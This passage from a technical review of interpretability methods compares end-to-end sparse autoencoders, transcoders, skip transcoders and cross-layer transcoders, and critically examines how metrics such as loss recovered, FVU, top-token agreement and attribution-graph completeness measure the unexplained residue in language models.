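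Both end-to-end SAEs used fewer latents overall, so the gain did not come from a larger dictionary. Part of this reduction seems to come from less feature splitting, where one broad latent breaks into several narrow ones. For example, the local SAE had separate latents for "by" in "led by", "stop by" and "posted by", while those in the downstream version responded to "by" or "from" in many contexts. The downstream version's latents were also at least as easy for a language model to describe as the local SAE's.

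End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training, because every step runs the language model itself. But the extra time doesn't explain the advantage. Braun and colleagues trained local SAEs on twice as much text and, separately, with a dictionary two thirds larger, and neither change noticeably improved the trade-off between L0 and loss.

### The same output by another route

The purely end-to-end SAE reproduced the activations at later layers much worse than the local SAE did, even though the two affected the loss equally. GPT-2 therefore reached similar predictions through different internal states, and may have computed them differently. If so, a description based on these latents would match the output but misdescribe how the model normally produces it. Bushnaq and colleagues test for a related problem in transcoders, which imitate whole MLP layers, by training them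 on the output and then testing them under different conditions.

Part of the mismatch is due to length alone. At layer 6, the end-to-end reconstructions were on average 31% as long as the original vectors (excluding the first position in each text, which behaves unusually). Even if their direction were perfect, the error would be at least 48% of the original squared length. GPT-2 can still work with the shorter vectors because each later component rescales the residual stream before using it, but shrinking a vector changes its size relative to what later layers add. When Braun and colleagues corrected for length, the match improved greatly, but the end-to-end SAE remained clearly worse than the others.

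A test with different random seeds points to the same weakness. Two local SAEs trained from different seeds learned similar directions, as did two SAEs of the downstream version. Two purely end-to-end SAEs learned quite different directions, although their L0 and loss hardly changed with the seed. Many dictionaries can evidently preserve GPT-2's output about equally well, so a good score doesn't show that any one of them contains the parts GPT-2 uses. This is awkward for reductionists who hope that better training will converge on a true set of features.

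Adding the downstream term made the errors at later layers almost the same as the local SAE's, while keeping nearly all of the reduction in active latents. Training took hardly any longer than training on the output alone.

But matching later activations only restores them to the accuracy of an ordinary SAE, which is itself imperfect. The reconstruction at layer 6 also remained much worse than the local SAE's. Agreement between seeds is limited evidence too, because both kinds of training are repeatable yet produce partly different dictionaries. Some of the downstream version's directions were very different from anything in the local dictionary. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that matching later activations may bring back some features that matter little to the output.

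### A short finetune

Most of the benefit turned out not to need end-to-end training from the start. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on squared error and switched to a combined loss only for the last 25 million tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{finetune}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\text{KL}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{squared error}}{\text{KL}}$$

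The factor $\alpha$ is recalculated for each batch to give the squared error and the KL divergence equal weight in the loss. Without $\alpha$, the two terms can differ in size by a factor of 50 to 1,000. Training on KL divergence alone preserved the output just as well but made the reconstruction much worse.

This finetune reduced the loss increase by 20% to 50%. On Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of 65,000 latents, it matched or beat full end-to-end training at 40, 80 and 160 active latents, in about half the time. It did worse at 20, where training had not converged. At 160 active latents, even an SAE trained only on squared error did as well as end-to-end training, so the large advantage of end-to-end training on GPT-2 small doesn't hold for every model and sparsity level.

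Karvonen also tried corrections that take less compute. A small linear or nonlinear layer placed after the SAE gave about 60% of the finetune's benefit, but adding one to an SAE that had already been finetuned gave almost no further benefit. An adapter of rank 2, which can change each of the SAE's weight matrices in only two independent ways, still gave more than half the benefit. Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained on squared error share a simple mistake that several methods can correct.

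Such a small adjustment could hardly add thousands of missing features, so more than half of the improvement probably comes from correcting the dictionary's existing output. This fits with what Engels and colleagues suspect, that SAEs introduce some of their own error. But between half and four fifths of the loss increase remains after finetuning.

On the loss curve of Bushnaq and colleagues' four-layer model, cutting the loss increase by 43%, from 0.23 to 0.13, raises the share of pretraining compute recovered from 11.8% to 26.9%. Other models have different curves, but a cut of this size can more than double the share recovered and still leave most of the compute unrecovered.

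Google DeepMind has since used the method on newer models. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe a collection of SAEs and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters (Google DeepMind, 2025). They finetuned "a select few" of their dictionaries with a version of Karvonen's loss in which the user sets the weight of the KL term, which shows that other researchers found the method useful. They do not say which model sizes these dictionaries were for, so we can't tell from the release whether the method's benefit grows or shrinks in larger models.

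### When the measure becomes the target

Braun and colleagues raise an objection to their own approach based on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They reply that interpretability researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so it makes sense to optimise for this directly.

The reply justifies training on the model's output, but it doesn't restore the measure's value as evidence. If an SAE trained only on activations preserves the model's output, that is some reason to think it has found directions the model uses, because nothing in its training rewarded that result. The same result is much weaker evidence about the latents of an SAE trained on the output, so that SAE has to be judged by tests that played no part in its training.

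Those tests gave mixed results. Karvonen used SAEBench, which tests how useful an SAE's latents are. One of its tests, RAVEL, checks whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its location, without altering others, such as the language people speak there. Finetuning improved RAVEL scores for SAEs with the older sparsity penalty but lowered them for SAEs that keep only the $k$ largest latents. SAEs trained end to end throughout scored notably lower on RAVEL and several other tests, despite having a similar loss.

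Karvonen suggests two explanations. The first is that end-to-end training has to process tokens in order, so each batch contains related text, which may harm the latents. But increasing the batch size from 2 to 32 during finetuning made little difference. The second is that the latents are closer to what the model uses but harder for people to interpret. That would be uncomfortable for reductionists, because a smaller residue would then come with parts that are harder to understand.

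Braun and colleagues tested subject-verb agreement, using phrases such as "the secretaries near the cars have". They measured how much of GPT-2's preference for the correct verb remained when an SAE's output replaced the activations. On these phrases, for SAEs with similar loss, the downstream SAE preserved 79% of the preference at layer 6, compared with 96% for the local SAE. At layer 10, the downstream SAE preserved 107% and the local SAE 79%. No type of SAE was consistently better across tasks, and Braun and colleagues call the results inconclusive.

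A recent experiment shows how far loss and fidelity can diverge. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a single SAE on activations from several layers of Llama 3.2 1B, choosing for each token the layer whose activation contributed most to the prediction. With 64 active latents, replacing those activations with reconstructions lowered the model's loss by 0.20. The loss recovered was 103%, so by that measure the residue would seem to be negative.

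However, the KL divergence from the original model was 495 on the scale Zeng and colleagues use, compared with 109 for an ordinary SAE. When they finetuned the decoder to match the original model's predictions, the divergence fell to 98 and the loss rose to 0.07 above the original. They regard the lower loss before finetuning as a benefit, and argue that the SAE removes parts of the activation that don't help the prediction. But it is a defect in an explanation of the model, which has to reproduce the model's mistakes too. Braun and colleagues avoid this problem by training on KL divergence, which penalises any departure from the original predictions, including improvements.

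### Captured, or no longer counted?

Training on the output can shrink the reported residue in two ways. The dictionary may capture more of what the model computes, or researchers may stop counting variance that has no effect on the output. Ignoring such variance is reasonable, but it doesn't explain any more of the computation.

Braun and colleagues give an example of the latter. At layer 10 of GPT-2 small, activations vary most along one direction, mainly because those at the first position of a text have extreme values along it. The local SAE reconstructed this direction accurately at every position. The downstream SAE did so at the first position, but elsewhere its reconstruction had a correlation of only 0.26 with the true value. To test whether this mattered, they replaced the values at all later positions with values from other texts. This changed the model's output by a KL divergence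 of only 0.01, less than for any of the next 29 directions in order of variance.

The downstream version therefore correctly left out the exact value. In a map of the two dictionaries, one region of latents pointing away from this direction contained 593 from the local SAE and only two from the downstream version. This change would worsen FVU, although the dictionary became simpler and the model's behaviour hardly changed. Using fewer latents here can also free some for features that do matter, in which case both effects occur together.

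If end-to-end training mainly found more important features, moving an activation along an end-to-end SAE's direction should change the output more than moving it along a local SAE's. Lee and Heimersheim tested this at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, using local, purely end-to-end and downstream SAEs with about 30 active latents each. The purely end-to-end directions changed the output least. The downstream directions changed it less than the local ones for small steps, and the difference narrowed for larger steps. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that end-to-end directions spread more evenly through the space, including parts to which the model is less sensitive. They also warn that comparing SAEs at the same L0 may be unfair, since end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance at a given L0.

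Lee and Heimersheim then moved activations along the SAEs' errors and measured how the output changed. For the end-to-end SAEs, it barely changed up to a distance of about 50, then changed sharply. Two unrelated activations at this layer are about 82 apart on average, so an error more than half that large had little effect. End-to-end training evidently moves much of the error into directions where it barely affects GPT-2's output, at least on the ordinary web text used in the experiment. This does not show that the same errors would be harmless on rarer kinds of text, where the model might use those directions.

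## Do transcoders leave less unexplained than autoencoders?

End-to-end training changes how researchers score a dictionary, but the dictionary still describes activations that the model has already computed. Even a perfect SAE on the output of an MLP would not explain how the MLP computes that output from its input. A transcoder is a wide, sparse network that predicts the MLP's output from its input, so researchers can run the model with the transcoder in place of the MLP.

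Others had suggested the idea, but Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, were the first to test it in depth. Their transcoder has nearly the same form as a basic SAE:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the input to the MLP. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

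A transcoder's loss differs from an SAE's only in its target, which is the MLP's output instead of $x$. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the input and output stay dense, and only the hidden layer between them becomes sparse.

### Connections that hold on every text

Dunefsky and colleagues wanted transcoders mainly for tracing circuits. When one SAE describes the input to an MLP and another describes its output, the effect of an input latent on an output latent passes through a very large number of neurons and depends on which of them are active. An experiment on one text might show that a latent for Polish surnames helps activate a later latent, but it would not show whether English surnames do the same, or whether Polish surnames have this effect in other texts.

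With transcoders, the nonlinearity sits inside each latent, and the direct path between two latents involves only addition. An earlier latent $i$ adds its decoder direction $d_i$ to the residual stream, scaled by its activation $z_i$. A latent $j$ in a later layer reads the stream through its encoder direction $e_j$. The direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ is therefore

$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The dot product depends only on the weights, so it stays the same across texts even though the activation $z_i$ changes. If the dot product is 0.5, a surname latent with an activation of 3 adds 1.5 to the later latent's input on any text, ignoring the rescaling that each component applies to the stream.

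These connections carry information about what a latent responds to. Dunefsky and colleagues picked latents from GPT-2 small at random and tried to work out what they responded to without reading any of the text. For one latent, the connections led back to semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket. The researchers guessed that it responded to semicolons in citations, and its strongest examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

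Shi and colleagues add that the dot product is a property of the transcoder, so it describes the language model only as far as the transcoder matches the MLP. The calculation leaves the transcoder's error out of the connections. It also takes the attention patterns as given and assumes that the later latent is already active. A circuit built this way can therefore be only as accurate as its transcoders, so the size of their residue matters.

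### Which figures are comparable

FVU is a poor basis for comparing SAEs with transcoders. An SAE on the residual stream and a transcoder reconstruct different vectors, so their FVUs are fractions of different totals. An SAE on the MLP's output has the same target as a transcoder, but the SAE receives that target as its input and only has to compress it, while the transcoder has to compute it from the MLP's input.

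Loss increase is a fairer measure if both methods replace the same MLP's output and use the same number of active latents. Even then, an equal loss increase favours the transcoder, because it also accounts for the MLP's computation. An SAE only reconstructs the output after the original MLP has run, while a transcoder approximates that output from the MLP's input without running the MLP.

The loss increase also depends on which activations are replaced. McDougall and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream consistently raise the loss more than SAEs on MLP or attention outputs, although their FVUs are roughly the same. A transcoder replaces only an MLP's output, which is one addition to the stream, while the SAE in the GPT-4 result replaced the whole stream. A small loss increase from a transcoder therefore doesn't show an improvement on that result.

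### Plain transcoders

Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs trained on the MLP's output, which is the fair comparison. They used GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. At the same L0, transcoders raised the loss no more than the SAEs did, and often less. The gap seemed to widen in the larger models. The latents were about equally interpretable. In a blind test on Pythia-410M, the researchers could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 from an SAE on the MLP's input. However, they had tuned the learning rate on transcoders and reused it for the SAEs, which may have favored the transcoders. They describe transcoders as roughly as unfaithful to the model as SAEs, although transcoders matched or beat SAEs in every comparison.

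They also looked at a single task, completing "The war lasted from 1737 to 17". GPT-2 small favours years after 1737, and the MLP in layer 10 plays a large part in this. A handful of transcoder latents recovered most of the model's performance, but it took many more neurons to do as well. The full transcoder never matched the original MLP, and one latent that raised the probability of all years about equally made the results worse.

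In *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google DeepMind researchers found the opposite for Gemma 2 2B, where transcoders raised the loss more than SAEs on the MLP's output at the same L0. The paper suggests several possible reasons. Transcoders may scale badly to larger or more modern models, whose MLPs have an additional gating step. The JumpReLU activation function, which gives each latent its own threshold, may help SAEs more than transcoders. Other training details could favour SAEs, or one of the two teams could have made an error in its code.

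Later results make some of these reasons less likely. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, trained both kinds of dictionary on Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens and keeping only the $k$ largest latents at each position. The plain transcoder tied with the SAE at the first layer and raised the loss slightly more at the other five layers compared. Pythia-160M is smaller than the Pythia models on which transcoders had done well, its MLPs have no gates, and these dictionaries did not use JumpReLU, so neither scale, gating nor JumpReLU can be the whole explanation. Tuning seems the most likely cause, since each team's training recipe suited the method that won.

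### A case with a known answer

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which parts a dictionary should find. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) avoided this problem in *Sparse Transformer* by training a small model whose MLPs are sparse by design. The model has five layers and was trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active contribute to the output at any position.

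They then trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, each with 8,192 latents and eight active at a time. The normalised error was 0.038 for the SAE and 0.010 for the transcoder. Both had the same target and the transcoder's task was harder, so its lower error is informative here. The transcoder's learned directions were also closer to the true parts. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's output direction and the nearest learned direction was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE.

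The neurons' own output directions would have made a valid dictionary for the SAE, so it did not lack capacity. It could apparently compress the outputs well enough with other directions. The transcoder might have had an advantage because it was built like the MLP it imitated, but it still scored higher (0.66 to 0.38) when Korznikov and colleagues allowed only four active latents.

This is the best evidence that transcoders, which imitate a computation, find its parts better than autoencoders, which compress its results. But it comes from a tiny model whose designers gave it sparse parts. Ordinary MLPs may not have such parts, and even in this model the transcoder's match was far from perfect.

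### The skip path

With 32 active latents, a transcoder can respond to small changes in its input in at most 32 independent ways. An MLP can respond in many more, because far more of its neurons are active at once. To make up for this, Paulo and colleagues added a linear path from input to output:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero. The matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ is the same for every input, and its entries all start at zero in training. The latents then only have to supply the part of the output that a single linear map can't.

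Plain and skip transcoders have the same input and target, so their fractions of variance unexplained (FVU) are comparable. On Pythia-160M, the skip path cut FVU by a quarter to a half, excluding the first layer, which had hardly any error to remove. At layer 4, FVU fell from 25.7% to 12.6%. The loss increase shrank by about a quarter to two fifths.

The table shows how much each kind of dictionary raised the loss, as a percentage of the original loss. Paulo and colleagues trained plain transcoders only on Pythia-160M.

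| Model | Latents | Active latents | SAE | Plain transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 32 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 64 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M | 65,536 | 32 | 0.49% | – | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 32 | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 32 | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

Skip transcoders beat SAEs in every row, by 12% to 67%. Their latents also scored higher on interpretability, again with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. But some of the figures look unreliable. The plain transcoder on Pythia-160M did worse with 64 active latents than with 32. More latents should reduce the error, so at least one training run probably went badly.

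The SAEs for Gemma 2 2B also look weak. At the four layers that Paulo and colleagues list, they explained only 17% to 22% of the variance in the MLP's output, compared with 67% to 82% for the skip transcoders. The largest gain in the table may therefore be partly due to a poor baseline. A test against SAEs as well tuned as Gemma Scope's would be more convincing.

Even the smaller increases matter, because a slight rise in loss can cancel the improvement from a large share of a model's training. These figures are also for replacing only one layer at a time.

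### Does the skip path explain anything?

L0 doesn't count the skip path, although the path's entire matrix is used at every position. In Pythia-160M, this matrix has about 590,000 entries, an eighth of the number of weights in the MLP that the transcoder replaces. If an MLP were exactly linear, a skip transcoder could reproduce it with no active latents. FVU and L0 would both be zero, and the explanation would consist of one large matrix.

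McDougall and colleagues defend the skip path by arguing that MLPs probably behave linearly to some extent. A model may also build up a single feature over several layers, partly through linear steps. They think a linear map describes this carry-over more faithfully than latents do, and lets the latents represent new or nonlinear structure instead. Circuit tracing still works with the skip path, because the effect of latent $i$ on latent $j$ through a skip path between them is $z_i\,(e_j \cdot W_{\text{skip}}\,d_i)$, which is again the product of an activation and a number that depends only on the weights.

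This is a reasonable defence, but it concerns how the path behaves more than what information it carries. Paulo and colleagues left it to future work to interpret the matrix and to compare the skip path with a purely linear approximation of the MLP. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 67% to 82% on Gemma comes from readable latents and how much from the matrix. The skip path simplifies the computation without dividing it into readable parts, so researchers should report its share of the gain separately from the latents' share.

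### Open suites, and a challenge from neurons

Researchers no longer have to train their own transcoders, because McDougall and colleagues have released a collection for every layer of the Gemma 3 models. These transcoders have about 16,000 or 256,000 latents and a target L0 of 10 or 100, and they come with or without the skip path. The team found that the skip path lowers FVU at a given L0, in line with the results on Pythia.

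Hanna and colleagues released transcoders with 163,840 latents each for the Qwen-3 models, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses them to trace circuits. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that the smallest Qwen-3 model and a replacement model that uses these transcoders agree on the most likely token 98.7% of the time. Agreement on the top token is a much looser test than KL divergence because it ignores all the other tokens. The figure also measures the effect of replacing all the layers together.

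In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with the MLPs' own neurons. They regard the Qwen transcoders as weak. Shabalin helped develop the skip transcoder, but the new results are much less favourable to transcoders. For the comparison, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons at each position, usually around 50, and set the rest to zero. On Gemma 3 4B this alone worked badly, with an FVU above 1. When they trained a single linear map to correct the output, the KL divergence fell below that of the transcoders, but the FVU remained much higher.

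They conclude that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. Adding a skip path to the neurons improved FVU but not KL divergence, which supports this. On Pythia, by contrast, the skip path also reduced the loss. The results may differ because the neurons already had a linear correction.

However, the comparison isn't quite even, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained their linear map partly on KL divergence, whereas transcoders are usually trained on squared error alone. Adding a similar KL term improved Karvonen's SAEs considerably, so it might also help transcoders catch up.

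Many transcoder latents are near copies of single neurons. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these copies account for 58% to 83% of all latent activations. Transcoders do capture some patterns that single neurons miss. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for common two-word phrases, the best-matching latent responded most strongly to the right phrase in 76% of cases, while the best-matching neuron almost never did.

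A larger dictionary added few latents that training could find reliably. On one layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random seed. When each transcoder had a million latents, only about 22,000 in one had a close match in the other. The layer itself has 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately, and nearly half of the matching latents were copies of these neurons.

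## How much of a whole model can a cross-layer replacement model reproduce?

Most of the transcoder results so far come from replacing one MLP at a time. Replacing every MLP at once degrades the model more than you would expect from those results.

### How errors build up

Let $x_\ell$ be the original residual stream entering layer $\ell$, and let $\delta_\ell$ be the difference between that stream and the one in a model with a transcoder in place of every MLP. Then

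$$\delta_{\ell+1} = \delta_\ell + \big[g_\ell(x_\ell + \delta_\ell) - g_\ell(x_\ell)\big] + \varepsilon_\ell$$

Here $g_\ell$ is everything the layer adds to the stream with the transcoder in place, and $\varepsilon_\ell$ is the transcoder's error on the original activations. A single-layer test introduces only one $\varepsilon_\ell$. The stream also carries the earlier error $\delta_\ell$ forward, and the term in brackets is the change $\delta_\ell$ causes in the layer's output, which may shrink or amplify that error.

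Small errors can add up quickly. If each of 17 substitutes had an independent 4% chance of changing the model's top prediction, at least one would change it about half the time. Real errors are not independent, so this is only a rough illustration.

### Writing to every later layer

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, tried to limit the problem with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer, as in an ordinary transcoder, but it can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $y_\ell$ for the original MLP output at layer $\ell$, the latents and the reconstruction are

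$$z_\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x_\ell), \qquad \hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, z_k$$

The matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}$ holds the directions that latents at layer $k$ write to layer $\ell$. All the layers train together to minimize the squared error summed over every MLP output, plus a sparsity penalty.

A late MLP output can therefore depend partly on latents from early layers, where less error has accumulated. The design also suits the many language models whose residual stream grows steadily from layer to layer. These models have to keep amplifying old information, or new information will drown it out. Per-layer transcoders need a separate latent for each round of amplification, but a CLT can use one latent for all of them.

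A CLT has more weights than a set of per-layer transcoders with the same number of latents. In a CLT with 17 layers, a latent at the first layer has 17 output directions and a latent at the last has one, for an average of nine. The CLT therefore has nine times as many decoder weights and five times as many weights overall. Both ratios grow with the number of layers. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a widely used AI processor. For the 9-billion-parameter version, training a CLT with 5 million latents on three times as much text would take about 3,800 hours.

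The extra weights of cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) do not fully explain their advantage over per-layer transcoders. CLTs needed far fewer latents, so with equal training compute they did better by some measures and about equally well by others. But L0, the number of active latents, makes CLTs look better than they are because it counts a latent that writes to 17 layers only once.

### Half of the harder tokens

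Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model with no MLP in its first layer and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. They then ran the research model, replacing every MLP output with the CLT's reconstruction. Goodfire, in *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, calls this a full replacement model.

With the largest CLT (10 million latents), the full replacement model agreed with the original on the most likely next token in 50% of cases. Larger CLTs agreed more often than smaller ones. CLTs also did better than per-layer transcoders, which did better than the model's own neurons with all the weaker activations set to zero. The comparison may understate what neurons can do, because it didn't include the kind of linear correction that later made neurons competitive with transcoders in Shabalin and Piotrowski's work.

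Ameisen and colleagues measured the 50% only on tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude uninteresting tokens. Agreement on all tokens would probably be higher, because a confident prediction is harder to overturn. The figure also can't be converted into a share of pretraining compute, so it doesn't show whether CLTs improve on the 10% of pretraining compute that Gao and colleagues found for an SAE on GPT-4.

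The reconstruction errors are easier to compare between the two models:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in the largest CLT | 10 million | 30 million |
| Active latents per position (L0) | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

The CLT for Haiku had three times as many latents, and more than twice as many were active at each position, yet its error was nearly twice as large. Larger CLTs reduced the error in both models, but a commercial model evidently needs a much larger dictionary to reach the same accuracy.

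Larger CLTs also had narrower latents. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. As the CLT grew, individual latents were active on fewer of the prompts. A smaller CLT might have latents closer to the general idea of saying "during", but it would capture less of the model's computation.

### An exact match on one prompt

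The full replacement model's output differs from the original model's so often that Ameisen and colleagues instead trace circuits with a local replacement model, which is valid for a single prompt.

They first run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the weights that determine how much each position takes from each earlier one. They also record the normalisation factors, the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream before each component reads it. The local replacement model uses these recorded values and does not recompute them. The CLT takes the place of the MLPs, as before. Finally, at every layer and position, they add an error node equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction:

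$$\hat{y}_\ell + (y_\ell - \hat{y}_\ell) = y_\ell$$

The local replacement model now reproduces every activation and output probability of the original on that prompt. But the equation holds for any $\hat{y}_\ell$, so an untrained CLT would give the same exact match. So would a CLT that always output zero, because the error nodes would then carry the whole MLP output. The match therefore does not measure the size of the residue, which is now in the error nodes.

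Freezing the attention patterns and normalisation factors makes the input to each latent a sum, as in Dunefsky and colleagues' circuits. The terms are contributions from earlier latents, the prompt's tokens and error nodes. Researchers can calculate each contribution exactly and draw them all as an attribution graph. However, the frozen values and errors apply to only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and differs from it elsewhere.

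Ameisen and colleagues also examined the connections that depend only on the weights, and found most of them hard to understand. Because millions of latents share one residual stream, two latents can have a strong connection even if they are never active together. Even among the strongest positive connections, a significant share joined latents that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. Connections became much clearer when the researchers looked only at latents active on simple addition problems.

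### Where a figure of 98.7% comes from

The 98.7% agreement that Mao and colleagues report for Qwen-3 0.6B is not directly comparable with the 50% figure, because the two experiments measured agreement on very different tokens. Mao and colleagues got the higher figure even though they used per-layer transcoders, which did worse than CLTs in Anthropic's tests.

| | Ameisen and colleagues | Mao and colleagues |
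|---|---|---|
| Model | 18-layer research model | Qwen-3 0.6B |
| Substitutes | One CLT with 10 million latents | 28 transcoders with 4.6 million latents in total |
| Text | Varied passages from a public dataset | Prompts for three memory tasks |
| Tokens tested | Correct predictions with under 80% confidence | First token after a fixed opening |
| Same top token | 50% | 98.7% |

Mao and colleagues studied software that lets a chatbot store facts about its user. They tested 50 prompts for each of three tasks, so 98.7% is 148 of 150 predictions. Each prompt ends with the opening of a structured answer, and the test covers only the next token. The prompt for one task includes an instruction to choose one of four words: ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NONE. The replacement model only has to preserve that choice, whereas ordinary text could continue in thousands of ways.

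Agreement on the top token is also easy when the original model is confident. If it gives one token a probability of 95%, that token is at least 19 times as likely as any other, and the substitutes have to distort the output a great deal to change which token comes first. If the top two tokens have probabilities of 40% and 38%, a tiny distortion is enough. Ameisen and colleagues removed the most confident predictions from their test, but Mao and colleagues describe no such filter.

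Mao and colleagues also report a KL divergence of only 0.0004 over the top 100 tokens, so the agreement on these prompts extends beyond the top token. But a low divergence is easier to reach when one token has nearly all the probability. Neither number covers other positions or other kinds of text. A useful baseline would be how often the top token stays the same when average activations replace every MLP output, because attention alone might be enough to produce some of these top tokens.

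Mao and colleagues trace their circuits in a local replacement model, which includes error terms and frozen attention, but they don't specify whether they also used these in the agreement test. If they did, the two models would agree almost perfectly by construction, and rounding could explain the few exceptions. Otherwise, the result is a real success for the transcoders on a narrow set of prompts, though the 28 transcoders have about 9.4 billion weights, some 16 times as many as the model they imitate.

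Mao and colleagues wanted to rule out poor transcoders as the reason they found no circuits for two of the tasks in this small model. A test on the same kinds of prompts suits that purpose, provided it left out the error terms, but it can't show how much of the whole model the transcoders reproduce.

### Tracing the output back to the prompt

Since a local replacement model always gives the right output, researchers need another way to measure how much of its computation passes through latents. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores for this. They take the absolute strength of every connection in the attribution graph and rescale the connections into each node so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, with $A_{t,s}$ for the connection from node $s$ to node $t$, the combined strength of all paths between any two nodes is

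$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$$

Every path traced back from the output ends either at a token of the prompt or at an error node, because nothing else in the graph lacks inputs. The replacement score is the share that ends at the prompt:

$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{prompt tokens}} B_{\text{output},\,e}$$

The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each node $n$, let $u_n$ be the share of its input that comes directly from error nodes and $w_n$ its influence on the output. Then

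$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_n w_n (1 - u_n)}{\sum_n w_n}$$

Completeness gives partial credit for a path that runs through several latents before it reaches an error node, but the replacement score gives none.

For one prompt, a line about patent examiners that ends in "telephone", the CLT scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Per-layer transcoders with the same total number of latents scored 0.78 and 0.37. Error nodes therefore supplied about a fifth of the input at each step with either method, and the two methods differed greatly only over whole paths.

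Path length is a likely explanation. If every node received a share $c$ of its input from readable sources and every path had $k$ steps, the replacement score would be $c^k$. The per-layer scores fit this formula with about four steps, and the CLT's scores fit it with just over two. Ameisen and colleagues measured path lengths directly on a different prompt and found averages of 3.7 and 2.3, respectively. This suggests that the CLT scores higher mainly because its paths have fewer steps where errors can enter, while the error at each step hardly changes.

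A shorter path is an improvement only if the original model computes its answer that way. When the model had to match Copenhagen with a country, the per-layer graph contained a path through seven Copenhagen latents in a row, which the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reduced to latents at the first layer. If the original model builds up the signal in stages, the CLT hides this. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found, in a toy model whose circuit was known, that CLTs can turn circuits with several steps into sums of single steps.

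The scores above are for single prompts, but Ameisen and colleagues also averaged them over 260 passages. Switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the averages most. Adding latents also helped considerably, with diminishing returns.

### From the full graph to a readable one

An unpruned attribution graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so researchers keep only the nodes and connections with the most influence on the output. This leaves out more of the computation. For a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, the completeness score fell as the graph became smaller:

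| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Ameisen and colleagues use the 55-node setting by default. They then group similar latents by hand and usually present only the most interesting part of the graph. They choose not to score these final diagrams, which often omit necessary but uninteresting steps, such as recognising that a prompt is a maths problem.

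Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They estimate that the attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a judgement of the graphs' usefulness, not a measurement of the residue. The published examples come from that quarter, and the researchers say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

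The residue also makes negative results hard to interpret. In one rhyming couplet, Lindsey and colleagues found that latents for "rabbit", the planned final word of the second line, were active before Haiku began writing that line. They found such latents in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the CLT may lack latents for the planned words.

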